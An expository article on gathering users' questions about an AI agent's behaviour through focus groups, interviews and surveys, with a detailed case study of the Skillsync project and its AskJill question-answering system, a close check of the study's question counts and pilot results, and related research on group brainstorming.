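# Using focus groups and co-design to find out what people ask about an AI agent's behaviour

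## What this kind of study is and what it produces

Designers who want an AI agent to explain its behaviour can begin by asking its future users what they would want to know. The designers bring a few of these users together in a moderated session, show them the agent or an early version of it, and write down the questions that come up. They then use the questions to help decide which explanations to build and what information the agent has to keep. An AI agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Recommenders and language models that use tools are both examples. An explanation is an answer to a person's question about what an agent did, does or would do, and why or how.

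Different questions need different information. *Designing a Communication Bridge between Communities* (Lee, Nandan and colleagues, 2023) describes focus groups about Skillsync, a web application that matches companies' training needs with college courses. One question from the groups was how "skills" and "credentials" differ. Two glossary definitions are enough to answer it, and someone can write them before the agent runs.

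*From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), a study of AI coding agents, quotes one user's request: "explain how you went from genkit to fetch?" Genkit is a toolkit for adding AI features to an app, and fetch is a standard function for requesting data over the web. The agent had evidently replaced Genkit with fetch. To answer, it needs a log of its own edits rather than a glossary. If the user also wants the reason, it needs a record of the error message or instruction that led to the change.

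*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) gives "Why did you clean the bathroom but not the kitchen?" as an example of a why-question to a household robot. An action log has no entry for the kitchen because the robot did nothing there. To answer, the robot must also have stored the options it considered and what ruled the kitchen out, perhaps a low battery or a closed door. Questions of the form "why this and not that?" are called contrastive questions, and they are hard to design for because developers have to decide in advance to record things the agent did not do.

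### Where the method comes from

Participatory design means designing a system together with the people who will use it or be affected by it. Muller and Druin, in *Participatory Design*, a handbook survey of the field, trace it to the Scandinavian workplace democracy movement, in which university researchers ran experiments in alliance with trade unions. They describe most conventional methods as one-directional, with developers analysing users' requirements, delivering a system and collecting usability data. Few of these methods give developers a chance "to learn something that we didn't know we needed to know". Muller and Druin prefer to work in a "third space", a setting that belongs to neither users nor developers, where each side can challenge the other's assumptions and both can learn. They take the idea from the cultural theorist Homi Bhabha, who wrote about colonised people living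 between two cultures.

A focus group is a moderated discussion of a set subject among a small number of chosen participants. Audience and market researchers have used focus groups since the 1940s, and holding one is not in itself participatory design. If the researchers collect the participants' questions and leave, information flows only one way, as in a survey. In co-design, participants also help shape the design itself, which here means the explanations. Wachowiak and colleagues point to one such study, in which Gebellí and co-workers worked with nurses in a geriatric unit on how to make a robot's behaviour understandable to them.

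Lee and colleagues placed their focus groups in a three-stage scheme that Clay Spinuzzi set out in 2005. In the exploration stage, designers use observation, interviews and walkthroughs to learn how people work. In discovery, designers and users work out together what the system should do for them. In prototyping, those ideas become something people can try. The focus groups belonged mainly to discovery, but participants were already looking at a prototype of Skillsync, so the stages overlap in practice.

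Muller and Druin also report doubts from within the field. Professional designers have expertise of their own, users disagree with one another, and it is unclear which kind of involvement suits which project. One researcher they cite would give users specific, detailed problems to work on and leave the system as a whole to others. Asking people for their questions is fairly modest by that standard, because they can say what puzzles them about an agent without knowing how it works.

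Researchers treated explanation as question answering before they used focus groups to find out what people ask. The practice comes from expert systems, programs that applied rules obtained from human specialists. One of these was MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infectious diseases. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the work by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question, written in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the question to a physician, so they built a translator. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to trace the reasoning from the current question up to the program's topmost goal. He also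 added HOW, which let the user follow the other branches of the reasoning downward.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977, Scott, Clancey and colleagues turned this experience into a design procedure. The first step is to decide what basic types of question the system should be able to answer. They list nine, including how the system made a certain decision, why it did not use a certain piece of information and what it is doing now. To answer such questions, MYCIN kept a "history tree" that recorded whether the program had asked the user or tried rules for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. The recorded failures allowed MYCIN to answer a physician who asked why it had ruled out streptococcus. The robot with the uncleaned kitchen needs the same kind of record.

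MYCIN's developers tried to anticipate users' questions themselves. When they reviewed some of the program's inadequate answers in 1979 and 1980, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information the program had about the patient and what had already come up in the conversation. In a focus group, the moderator can ask people what they meant by an ambiguous question instead of guessing, as developers must when they list the questions themselves.

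In *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (2022), Goel, Sikka and colleagues combined the two traditions in their work on Skillsync. They took the questions from focus groups and the answers from an explicit model of how the agent is built.

### Why designers start from questions

The alternative is to start from existing explanation techniques. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, criticise research on explainable AI (XAI) for doing this and for relying on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. One of the most popular techniques lists the features that weighed most in a model's prediction. For example, it might show that sneezing and headache contributed to a prediction of flu. Liao and colleagues describe the usefulness of this to a doctor as questionable.

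Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM. One of them, who worked on a supply-chain tool, said its users need to know why the system expects a delivery to be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do anything about the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. A list of feature weights might contain that information, but a team that chose this technique before finding out what users needed would have no particular reason to check.

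Wachowiak and colleagues provide some numerical evidence on the same point. They recruited 100 people online, showed them short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions, which they sorted into 12 main categories. Participants gave why-questions the second-lowest average importance, although research on explainable robots has concentrated on them. They cared most about how the robot would deal with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure that its actions are correct. This is a reason to be wary of building a "why" button first, but the ratings deserve some caution because participants were rating questions they had written themselves, after watching a robot for about half a minute. People who had lived with the robot for a month might rate them differently.

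Unwanted explanations can also cause problems. Klünder (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, treats explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality the software should have, like security, rather than a task it performs. The paper reviews earlier studies that found explanations can make a system harder to use, add to the user's mental load and even cause stress. A study of users' questions is therefore useful partly because it helps designers decide which explanations to leave out.

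Starting from techniques has some merit, because users will ask for things that no current method can compute, and a designer who does not know the methods may promise too much. Liao and colleagues themselves prepared for their interviews by listing questions that existing algorithms could answer, because they expected practitioners to lack a shared technical understanding of the subject.

It helps to decide what to explain before deciding how to explain it, as Eiband and colleagues did in a design process that Liao and colleagues describe. For MYCIN's RULE command, for example, the team translated the rule from LISP into English, which changed how the program gave its explanation but not what it explained. Users' questions mostly help designers decide what to explain. Designers learn much less from them about whether the answer should be a sentence or a diagram, or how long it should be.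 To settle that, they have to show people possible explanations and let them make changes, as in co-design.

### From transcript to recorded data

A complete study produces five things, each made from the one before. The table shows how the kitchen question would appear in each if a participant had raised it in a session.

| Product | What it contains | The kitchen question at this stage |
|---|---|---|
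| Transcript | What participants said, and what they were looking at when they said it | The participant's own words, next to the scene that prompted them |
| Question set | The questions, cleaned of duplicates and classified | A contrastive question, grouped with others about skipped tasks |
| Ranking | An order of priority and the basis for it | A position by frequency, by importance or by both |
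| List of required explanations | What the system must be able to answer | For any task left undone, the robot can give the reason |
| List of data to record | What the agent must store in order to answer | Tasks considered, the task dropped and the condition that ruled it out |

The transcript matters because people do not always phrase a need for explanation as a question, and a note-taker who listens only for questions would miss needs expressed in other ways. In the sessions that Lee and colleagues ran, for example, one company participant said of the terms on the screen, "I want some definition underneath these."

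A ranking of questions is hard to use unless the researchers state whether it measures frequency or importance. In the household-robot data, questions about the details of how the robot carried out a task were the most frequent, at 21.4 per cent, but questions about difficult scenarios ranked higher in importance. A team using this study would therefore start with different questions depending on which measure it chose.

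Developers must use their judgement to draw up the list of required explanations. They must weigh what users asked against what the system can support, and will have to leave some questions out. They must also generalise to avoid building a separate answer for every wording. Goel and colleagues turned common patterns in the questions they had collected into templates, so that a single stored definition can answer many different wordings of a question about what a term means.

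The last product is the most urgent for designers. Wachowiak and colleagues give examples of what a robot may need to log: its past actions, the states of objects, the limits of its capabilities and the sources of its knowledge. If the agent does not record why it skipped the kitchen at the time, developers may be unable to recover the reason later. Language models have made such gaps harder to notice. MYCIN drew its answers about a consultation from the history tree, and without that record it would have had nothing to retrieve. A language model can still produce a fluent answer without the relevant log, but Wachowiak and colleagues warn that the answer may be statistically likely text with no connection to what the robot actually did.

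Someone judging a finished study can read the table from the bottom up. Each item of recorded data should lead back to an explanation, then to a question, then to something a participant said. If an item can't be traced all the way back to a participant, the requirement came from the developers. It may still be reasonable, but they should not present it as something the users asked for.

### Question sets, question banks and questions asked in use

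A question set is specific to one system, while a question bank is a general list of questions that people ask about AI systems, written for reuse. The XAI Question Bank that Liao and colleagues published is an example of a bank. Designers can use a bank to prompt discussion or to look for gaps in their own set. A bank does not show how often the users of their system ask each question, and it will not include questions about that system's own terms, such as the difference between "skills" and "credentials" in Skillsync. The household-robot collection is between a set and a bank, since it covers a single kind of agent but many tasks and several makes of robot.

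Elicited questions, which participants ask because researchers invited them, also differ from questions people ask during ordinary use. The question about skills and credentials was elicited. The one about genkit and fetch came from a person who had a working program on the screen and wanted to know how it had come about.

Elicited questions are easier to collect, but there is more reason to doubt them. Klünder describes two ways asking people directly can mislead. One is hypothetical bias, which arises because people are judging what they would want in an imagined situation. The other is a "why-not mentality", where people asked whether they need an explanation tend to say yes because they see no disadvantage in having one. The instructions can add to the problem. Wachowiak and colleagues required two questions in answer to their main prompt, so even a participant with no curiosity about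 the robot had to think of something.

Questions from ordinary use avoid much of this, but they require a running agent and a way to ask it questions. They arrive too late to influence what the first version records, and people may not ask what they assume the system cannot answer. Lee and colleagues collected both kinds. They held focus groups before the pilot of AskJill, the question-answering system inside Skillsync, and later logged the questions people typed into it and used these to plan new features.

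## A complete example: the Skillsync focus groups and the AskJill answering system

The Skillsync study is worth following from start to finish because the researchers published their session plan, question counts, pilot results and an account of how the answering system works, so readers can check these against one another. They held the sessions in late 2020 and ran the pilot in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT was released. A team starting now would probably build the answering system differently, but it would still have to decide what to ask people and what to do with their questions.

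### What Skillsync and AskJill do

Companies that need to retrain staff often turn to local colleges. *Intelligent links* (Robson, Kelsey and colleagues, 2022) explains that this can be frustrating because personnel managers have trouble saying which skills they need, and college offices have trouble understanding what the company wants. In Skillsync, a company user sends a college a training request that describes the trainees and the skills they should gain. A college user replies with a training proposal, which lists courses the college could offer.

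Skillsync uses language models to pick out "knowledge, skills and abilities", or KSAs, from job descriptions and course catalogues. It then computes an alignment score from 0 to 100, which shows both sides how well the proposed courses cover the requested skills. The company Eduworks led the project, and Georgia Tech was one of its partners. In September 2020, as the focus groups were starting, Georgia Tech (2020) announced up to $5 million in funding for prototypes and pilots.

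Users type questions to AskJill in a text window inside Skillsync. Researchers at Georgia Tech adapted AskJill from Jill Watson, their virtual teaching assistant, which answered students' routine questions on online course discussion forums. Robson and colleagues argue that people who don't know what Skillsync means by "skill", or by dozens of other terms, will find it hard to use and have less confidence in its results. Molnar, Mehta and Robson (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), the Future of Work*, say AskJill is meant to help users with whatever they are doing and, more importantly, to increase their understanding of the AI and their trust in it.

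Vocabulary was a particular concern because the users came from both companies and colleges. One company participant pointed out that people in business would read "competencies" as a management term, while a college might read it as a term about teaching.

### Five sessions on Zoom

Fifteen volunteers, eleven women and four men, each took part in one of five focus groups. Ten worked for three companies in different parts of the United States. The other five were administrators or educators at three colleges and universities. The groups met on Zoom because of the Covid-19 pandemic.

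Lee and colleagues describe the same plan for every session. It began with a 10-minute introduction to Skillsync and its prototype, followed by 10 minutes of general discussion about how people create training requests and proposals. The participants then split into a company group and a college group for 45 to 50 minutes. A facilitator shared a screen, demonstrated how a company requests training and how a college responds, and paused at several pages to ask what people would want to ask AskJill. One prompt was "What questions come to your mind when you look at this page?" Participants also thought aloud as they went.

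Afterwards everyone returned to the main meeting for a debrief. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to vocabulary and to speak up if they were unsure of a term. Company and college participants could then compare how they used words such as "credentials", including words that did not appear in Skillsync.

The groups were very small. Fifteen people over five sessions is an average of three per session, or two company participants and one college participant after the split. Lee and colleagues do not give the attendance at each session, but some of the college "groups" were probably one person and a facilitator, which is closer to an interview. For those participants, the debrief would have been the main chance to hear from other users.

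The prompts also shaped the questions. While participants looked at the interface, the facilitator asked what they would ask AskJill about how to use it. This was a good way to find out which buttons and labels confused people, but it was less likely to produce the questions someone would ask after submitting a real request and getting a disappointing list of courses.

### The explanatory ladder

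The researchers sorted the questions with what they call an explanatory ladder. They derived it from a Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) model, a structured description of an agent's goals, the procedures that achieve them and the information they use. The ladder has three main categories, and explanations are supposed to get deeper towards the top:

- Vocabulary, at the bottom, covers the meaning of the agent's terms.
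- Knowledge covers the information the agent works with, divided into raw data and what the agent infers from it.
- Reasoning, at the top, covers the context of the current interaction, the tasks, and the process for accomplishing them.

Goel and colleagues presented the results at a workshop in Vienna in July 2022. They had extracted 52 questions, 31 relevant to company users and 21 to college users. The table gives their counts, with example questions that Lee and colleagues published.

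| Category | Subcategory | Example | Company | College | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Vocabulary | How do you define "trainees"? | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge | Inferred knowledge | What does alignment score tell us about? | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Knowledge | Raw data and information | Whose courses am I searching now? | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Reasoning | Context | Who are my potential providers? | 5 | 3 | 8 |
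| Reasoning | Task | How do I filter training course results? | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Reasoning | Process | When can I expect to receive the proposal back? | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | | | 31 | 21 | 52 |

Although 34 of the 52 questions (65 per cent) are classified as Reasoning, the examples suggest that participants did not mainly want to know how Skillsync reaches its results. The largest subcategory consists of requests for instructions, such as how to filter a list of courses, and an ordinary manual could answer many of these. In the questions that the two papers print, no participant asks why Skillsync recommended a particular course or gave a particular score.

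A question's place on the ladder is also a poor guide to how hard it is to answer. "How do I filter training course results?" is on the top rung, but a developer can write one answer for everybody. "Whose courses am I searching now?" is on the middle rung, and the answer depends on what the user has on the screen.

### Fifty-two questions or sixty-two?

Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the same five groups and fifteen people but report 62 questions, 36 from the company side and 26 from the college side. Vocabulary makes up 20 per cent of that total, compared with 4 per cent in the count of 52. Neither paper explains the difference.

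Converting Lee and colleagues' percentages back into whole questions shows roughly where the extra questions went. Vocabulary made up 19 per cent of the company questions and 23 per cent of the college questions, which is 7 out of 36 and 6 out of 26, or 13 altogether. (Thirteen out of 62 is nearer 21 per cent than 20, but 21 would make the published column add up to 101.) The same calculation for the other categories gives the following comparison.

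| Subcategory | Count of 52 | Count of 62, inferred from percentages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 2 (4%) | 13 (21%) | +11 |
| Inferred knowledge | 10 (19%) | 9 (15%) | −1 |
| Raw data and information | 6 (12%) | 6 (10%) | 0 |
| Context | 8 (15%) | 8 (13%) | 0 |
| Task | 16 (31%) | 16 (26%) | 0 |
| Process | 10 (19%) | 10 (16%) | 0 |

The counts in the third column are inferred from rounded figures, but they add up to exactly 62. The published percentages for task questions also work out at 10 for companies and 6 for colleges, the same as in the count of 52. The simplest explanation is that the later count includes ten more questions, all about vocabulary, and that one college question moved from inferred knowledge to vocabulary.

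The extra questions may come from the debrief, where the researchers had asked people to ask about unfamiliar terms. If so, they are weaker evidence of what users would ask unprompted. However, Lee and colleagues say they grouped the questions by the Skillsync screen on display during the separate sessions, which counts against the debrief being the source.

The researchers may instead have changed their rules for what to count. A looser rule would include comments such as the participant's wish for "some definition" under the terms on the screen. A looser rule about duplicates would also raise the count, and there is some sign that they used one. Lee and colleagues list "How are 'KSAs' different from tasks?" separately from a question about how KSAs, competencies and tasks differ, though a stricter analyst might have merged the two.

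The discrepancy matters because Lee and colleagues conclude that both groups saw glossary help as a key feature. If there were 13 vocabulary questions, vocabulary is the second-largest of the six subcategories, and the two groups contributed almost equally. If there were 2, it is the smallest, and no college participant asked about it. A team that ranked features by the count of 52 would have put the glossary last and would have had no evidence from the questions that both groups needed it. Task questions outnumber vocabulary questions in both counts.

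The team also had reasons to favour a glossary before the focus groups met on Zoom. Lee and colleagues hypothesised that glossary help would emerge as one of the target features. They regard a shared vocabulary as a stepping stone to more complex features. This is sensible, since a user who doesn't know what a training request is will struggle to follow instructions for completing one. Robson and colleagues add that the team based AskJill on a version it had already built for VERA, an online laboratory where learners simulate ecosystems. That version explained the terms in a user guide, and its typology of questions was the starting point for Skillsync's.

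The glossary was still a reasonable choice, since it was cheap and the technology existed. But those practical reasons are a stronger case for building it first than the number of questions is, at least until someone publishes the full list of questions and where each one occurred in the transcript.

### From templates to training questions

Fifty or sixty questions are far too few to train a classifier of this kind, so the team used its templates, which are questions with a gap for a term, to generate more. For example, "What is an alignment score?" becomes "What is ___?", which works for every other term in the glossary.

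Researchers wrote the templates for the original Jill Watson by hand, using word sequences that recurred in students' questions from earlier courses (Goel, Sikka and Gregori, 2021, *Agent Smith*). Skillsync was new and had no archive of past questions, so the questions came from focus groups instead. Lee and colleagues list 25 templates for glossary questions, including direct requests such as "What is the definition of ___?" and statements such as "I am confused by ___", which a user might type without thinking of it as a question.

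The team then used Agent Smith, a program that generates questions by automatically combining templates with keywords. Each question is labelled with its intent, the kind of answer the user is looking for. For example, "What is an alignment score?" is labelled "vocabulary", and "What is the goal of a training proposal?" is labelled "goals" because it comes from a template about the purpose of tasks.

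AskJill's database held definitions of 41 terms and a model of 10 tasks. The tasks formed a hierarchy, from creating a training plan down to clicking a button or uploading a file. For each task, the team recorded the goal, subtasks, inputs and outputs.

Twenty-five glossary templates and 41 terms would make 1,025 questions before counting synonyms such as "RFP" for a training request, and the task templates add more. The finished training set contained 1,511 questions, some from real users and the rest anticipated by the team from its templates. Goel and colleagues do not say how many came from each source.

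According to the Agent Smith paper, building Jill Watson took an estimated 500 person-hours in 2016, and the program cut that to around 25 for a new version. For one university course, it generated 24,587 labelled questions. But these questions only add wordings and combinations. If nobody in the focus groups or on the team had thought to ask where the course data came from, the program would not have generated that question.

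### How AskJill answers a question

Suppose a college user types "What is an alignment score?" into the window. AskJill handles the question in five steps:

1. Skillsync sends the text to AskJill, which parses it.
2. The intent classifier, a machine-learning model on IBM's Watson platform, decides which kind of question it is. It chooses between vocabulary and the four kinds of task question, and here it chooses vocabulary.
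3. A set of rules turns the intent and the term into a structured query, which asks the database for the definition of "alignment score".
4. The database returns the stored definition: a representation of how well a training plan covers the training objectives the company requested.
5. If AskJill's confidence is above a set threshold, it puts the answer into conversational form and displays it.

AskJill then asks the user "Was this answer helpful?" and stores the reply for later retraining. When it cannot answer, it suggests topics it can answer questions about. The VERA version had a confidence threshold of 97 per cent, so it was designed to answer only when its confidence was very high.

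The classifier only helps to select an answer, and a person has written every definition in advance. This makes the answers predictable and easy to correct, but AskJill cannot answer questions that depend on what has just happened. In 2021, AskJill could only retrieve answers. Researchers have since combined TMK models with language models.

Several participants felt overwhelmed by the amount of text in Skillsync, where users had to scroll through long lists of courses, so the team limited each answer to 160 characters. The definition of the alignment score, for example, is 114 characters long.

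The design was less well suited to questions that compared terms. Many of the vocabulary questions in the sessions were about the difference between terms, such as "skills" and "credentials", or "existing skills" and "targeted skills". But the requirements for the pilot allow a user to ask about only one term at a time, and the published templates have room for only one. The team tried to help by requiring more nuanced definitions for terms with similar meanings, but the user still had to look up each term and compare the definitions.

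A second example from Goel and colleagues shows a different weakness. A user asks "What is the reason for completing a training request?" and the classifier correctly labels this as a question about goals. AskJill then retrieves the goal stored for that task, which is that a company creates a training request to detail a need it hopes an educational partner can address. This text is identical to the glossary definition of "training request". It more or less answers the question, but the user would have read the same text if the classifier had labelled the question as a request for a definition.

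### The test on training questions

Goel and colleagues report that AskJill correctly answered all 1,511 questions in its training set. This shows that the parts were connected properly and that the database had an entry for every question the team had prepared. It is very weak evidence of how AskJill would do with anyone else's questions, because the classifier was trained on these questions and their correct labels.

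Goel, Nandan and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation as Question Answering based on Design Knowledge*, used the same template method to produce 3,053 training questions for the VERA version of AskJill, which answered all of them correctly. But when real users asked it 31 different questions, it answered 19, or 61 per cent. Some of those users were members of the researchers' own laboratory, who might be expected to know what to ask.

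Most of the 12 failures were questions about the parameters and properties of simulations, or about how to do something in a particular simulation. Only one involved a missing definition, so the templates were not too narrow in their wording. *Explanation as Question Answering based on User Guides* (Goel, Nandan and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, describes these questions as outside AskJill's competence. People wanted to know things that the designers had not planned for, which a test built from the designers' own templates could not have revealed. The team responded by adding the missing information to the user guide and retraining the system.

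### The pilot

Between June and September 2021, a period that included Skillsync's pilot trial with partner companies and colleges, seven users asked AskJill 219 questions, or 106 not counting repeats. Goel and colleagues judged that AskJill had answered 200 of the 219 correctly (91 per cent).

They sorted the 19 failures by cause:

- Ten questions were outside AskJill's competence. The example they give is "What is the weather today?"
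- Eight used old names for parts of the interface that the developers had since removed.
- One contained a major language error.

Collected questions can go out of date quickly. After the developers changed the interface, AskJill could no longer answer questions that used the old names. Keeping those names as synonyms would probably have let it answer most of these eight questions, since the database already allowed several keywords for one term.

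The ten questions outside AskJill's competence are harder to interpret because there is only one example, a question about the weather. Failing to answer that is hardly a fault, since the weather has nothing to do with Skillsync. But others among the ten may have been legitimate questions that AskJill had no means of answering, such as where the job data came from or why a score was low.

Users gave positive feedback on the correct answers, although sometimes they gave no feedback. This is encouraging, but it only measures whether people found a particular answer useful. The team did not report any measure of trust, which was supposed to be the more important goal.

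### Why 91 per cent and 35 per cent are so far apart

The pilot version of AskJill handled only vocabulary and task questions. Those two categories contain 18 questions (35 per cent) in the count of 52 and about 29 (47 per cent) in the count of 62. So between half and two-thirds of the focus-group questions fell into categories that AskJill did not cover, yet it answered nine out of ten questions in the pilot.

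Ninety-one per cent is the share of typed questions that AskJill answered correctly, whereas 35 per cent is the share of focus-group questions in categories it was designed to handle. Nobody has reported testing AskJill on the 52 focus-group questions. The share it would answer could be lower than 35 per cent, because a how-to question about filtering courses might not match any of the ten tasks. It could also be higher, because the glossary definition partly answers "What does alignment score tell us about?", which counts as inferred knowledge.

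Repeated questions could have inflated the pilot result, though not by much. If AskJill always gave the same answer to the same question, the worst case is that all 19 failures were different questions. It would then have answered 87 of the 106 different questions correctly, or 82 per cent, which is still far above 35 per cent.

Users probably also learned what to ask. Whenever AskJill failed to answer, it suggested topics it had been trained on, which gave people a reason to switch to a different kind of question. The team also gave live training demonstrations during development, so some users may have started with a good idea of what AskJill could do. A high score would then partly reflect users' willingness to stay within its limits, and the log would not include some questions they had but didn't ask.

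The situations were different too. In the focus groups, a facilitator asked people what they would want to know about each page, whereas in the pilot people could find out how a filter worked by clicking around. Some of the focus group questions may have been ones that nobody would bother to type. The developers had also changed the interface considerably by the time of the pilot, and may have removed some of the things that had puzzled people in 2020.

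Finally, only seven people took part. They asked an average of 31 questions each, which seems a lot for somebody filling in a training request and suggests they were trying out the system. The question about the weather also suggests this. One or two enthusiasts working through the glossary could have produced much of the 91 per cent. Goel and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and the result is best read as a sign that AskJill worked reliably on questions within its range. It is still uncertain how much of what users wanted to know lay within that range. The focus groups are better evidence on that point because participants asked their questions before AskJill could influence them.

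### What AskJill could not explain

AskJill could not explain individual decisions, which is the most serious limitation that Goel and colleagues acknowledge. It could define an alignment score, but a college user whose proposal scored 62 could not find out why it had not scored 80. This mattered in practice because the college participants in the focus groups were particularly interested in the score and wanted to judge more confidently how well their courses matched a request.

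To answer, AskJill would need a record of how Skillsync arrived at that number. Robson and colleagues explain that Skillsync estimates how well courses support each requested skill and accounts for how much weight the company gave each one. A useful explanation might be that the proposal covered four skills well but had no course for the fifth, which the company had marked as a priority. Skillsync would have to save the individual matches and weights when it calculated the number, much as MYCIN saved its history tree. Goel and colleagues suggest that a future version could keep such a trace and replay it.

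*AskJill in SkillSync*, from Georgia Tech's Design & Intelligence Laboratory, describes AskJill's aim as explaining Skillsync's "vocabulary, functions, and processing". The pilot version covered the vocabulary and some of the functions, but little of the processing, which is the part that uses AI.

Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some users had more trouble completing requests and proposals than understanding the terms, but the team focused on the glossary for the pilot because time and resources were short. Some participants hoped for something closer to a coach that could tell them whether they were putting together a good request, which even a complete glossary cannot do.

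The team held a second round of focus groups in the spring of 2022 and used the findings to plan features based on the task and knowledge models. The team also used the findings in designing a model of Skillsync's methods, which AskJill would need in order to explain how Skillsync produces its results.

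## Choosing between focus groups, interviews and surveys, and whom to invite

The Skillsync team prepared its pilot with focus groups alone, so we can't tell whether the same fifteen people would have asked more in interviews or in a survey. Klünder compared focus groups, interviews and surveys at a large German IT consultancy whose employees use a web-based program for personnel management. The study counted "explanation needs", things about the program that employees wanted explained. The count is generous because it includes a category for features that users found missing.

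### Three methods at one company

Klünder held two focus groups of six employees and interviewed 18 people one at a time. Another 895 people started an online survey, but only 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers. Many dropped out after the questions about how they used the software and the introduction to explainability.

Participants in the groups and interviews used the program for up to three minutes, heard a short introduction to explainability and then said what they needed explained. One focus group and nine interviewees had a list of categories from the start, such as system behaviour, interaction, and privacy and security. The other group, the other nine interviewees and everyone in the survey answered an open question before seeing the list. The answers to the open question give the fairest comparison of the methods because nobody had seen the list yet.

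| Measure | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Needs mentioned in the open phase | 20 | 103 | 409 |
| Distinct needs | 19 | 96 | 327 |
| Distinct needs per person | 3.2 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Distinct needs per person-hour | 5.9 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Distinct needs after people had also seen the list | 27 | 133 | 364 |

Interviews produced more than three times as many distinct needs per person as the focus group. The survey collected the most in total because it reached so many people, although a fifth of the mentions repeated a need already on the list.

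Person-hours include the moderator's time as well as the participants'. The paper prints the three values for needs per person-hour as 5:54, 12:42 and 9:14, apparently because someone formatted decimal numbers as hours and minutes. The text gives the highest as 12.42 and attributes it to the interviews that used the category list from the start, but those interviews produced 10.1 needs per person-hour.

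A team with plenty of participants but few researchers would care more about the moderator's time. By the timings in the paper's table, one moderator collected the group's 19 needs in 28 minutes, or about 41 an hour, while interviewing nine people took about three and a half hours and produced 27 an hour. But the paper's text gives longer focus groups and much shorter interviews than its table does, and with those figures the interviews also produce more needs per hour of the moderator's time.

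### Showing the category list late

The category list brought out needs that the open question had missed. The nine interviewees who answered the open question before seeing the list went from 96 distinct needs to 133, a gain of 39 per cent, and the focus group went from 19 to 27. The list added only 11 per cent in the survey. The nine interviewees who had the list from the start named 105 distinct needs, so asking openly first produced about a quarter more.

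None of the interviewees mentioned privacy and security in answer to the open question, but three needs of this kind came up after they had seen the list. People may well care what a personnel program does with their data but not think of it in a short session. But a list shown at the start may also steer people. The focus group that began with it put 13 of its 23 needs into one category, domain knowledge, compared with 5 of 19 in the group that began without it.

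Some of the gain may have come from in effect asking people twice, rather than from the list. Klünder had no comparison group that answered the open question a second time without seeing the categories. Even so, using this order takes little extra time. The second phase of the interviews yielded 37 more needs for about four more person-hours, or roughly nine an hour, which is still a higher rate than the focus group achieved in its first phase.

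### How much weight the comparison can bear

Each condition had one focus group, so the group figures describe the behaviour of six particular people. The groups also differed in that only one had members who knew each other well. Klünder ran no statistical tests.

The groups met in person while the interviews took place online, but this difference probably matters less. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* describes 24 focus groups and 48 interviews that one researcher ran with women in North Carolina about risks in pregnancy. They took place face to face, by video or in writing. People said more when they could see each other, but the themes did not differ significantly.

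The coding is a bigger worry, because one engineer decided which needs counted as distinct and consulted a second only in doubtful cases. Nelson and Frontczak (1988) found that who scores a focus-group transcript has a moderate to large effect on the number and quality of ideas recorded, but that it makes little difference whether the participants know one another. A count can also change substantially without any new sessions, as with the Skillsync team's 52 or 62 questions.

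The paper's text contradicts its own breakdown by category in two places, and the breakdown is more reliable. The text says that needs about the business came mainly from focus groups, but the breakdown shows none from the focus groups or interviews and six from the survey, rising to nine once people had seen the list. The text also describes 327 survey needs, 96 interview needs and 19 focus-group needs as exclusive to their method, but those are the full totals, which include 24 needs shared by the survey and the interviews.

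The overlap figures for the late-list phase do add up. Of the 133 needs found in interviews, 105 appeared in neither of the other methods. Klünder concludes that each method captures a different perspective and recommends combining surveys with interviews. But if almost every need people mention is new, a second set of nine interviews would hardly overlap with the first either. Without a comparison between two such sets, the small overlap mostly suggests that all three methods were still far from finding every need.

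Finally, the study concerned personnel software, not an AI agent. People who watch an agent choose its own actions have more reason to ask why it did something, and a group might be better at working out such questions than at listing unclear menu items. The study can't show whether this is true. But its result for groups agrees with older, much better controlled research, so it would be unwise to dismiss it as peculiar to one company.

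### Why groups produce fewer ideas

Psychologists have compared brainstorming in groups with brainstorming alone since the 1950s. To make the comparison fair, they pool the ideas of, say, four people working separately, remove the duplicates and compare the total with that of a real group of four. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. There was no difference in the other four, which all used pairs.

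Diehl and Stroebe tested three possible reasons why people produce fewer ideas in groups. People may make less effort when their ideas are pooled, they may fear criticism, or they may lose ideas while waiting to speak. In the experiment that separated the third reason from the others, the researchers gave 60 psychology students, in groups of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Some groups talked together as usual. In others, the students worked in separate rooms, and some of these groups had a panel of lights that showed who was speaking.

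| Condition | Average ideas per set of four |
|---|---|
| Talking together | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, able to hear each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting for a turn, unable to hear each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, with lights that they could ignore | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn was enough to halve the number of ideas, even among students who could not hear or judge one another. Talk filled only 73 per cent of the group sessions, so the students were not short of time. Diehl and Stroebe suspect that people can hold only a few ideas in mind and stop forming new ones while they wait, and suggest letting them write their ideas down.

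Each condition had only three sets of students, but later work is consistent with this result. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined the results of earlier studies and found greater losses in larger groups, when the experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas instead of writing them. According to *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010), a review of three decades of this research, other people's ideas can be stimulating, and groups may benefit from them once nobody has to wait their turn.

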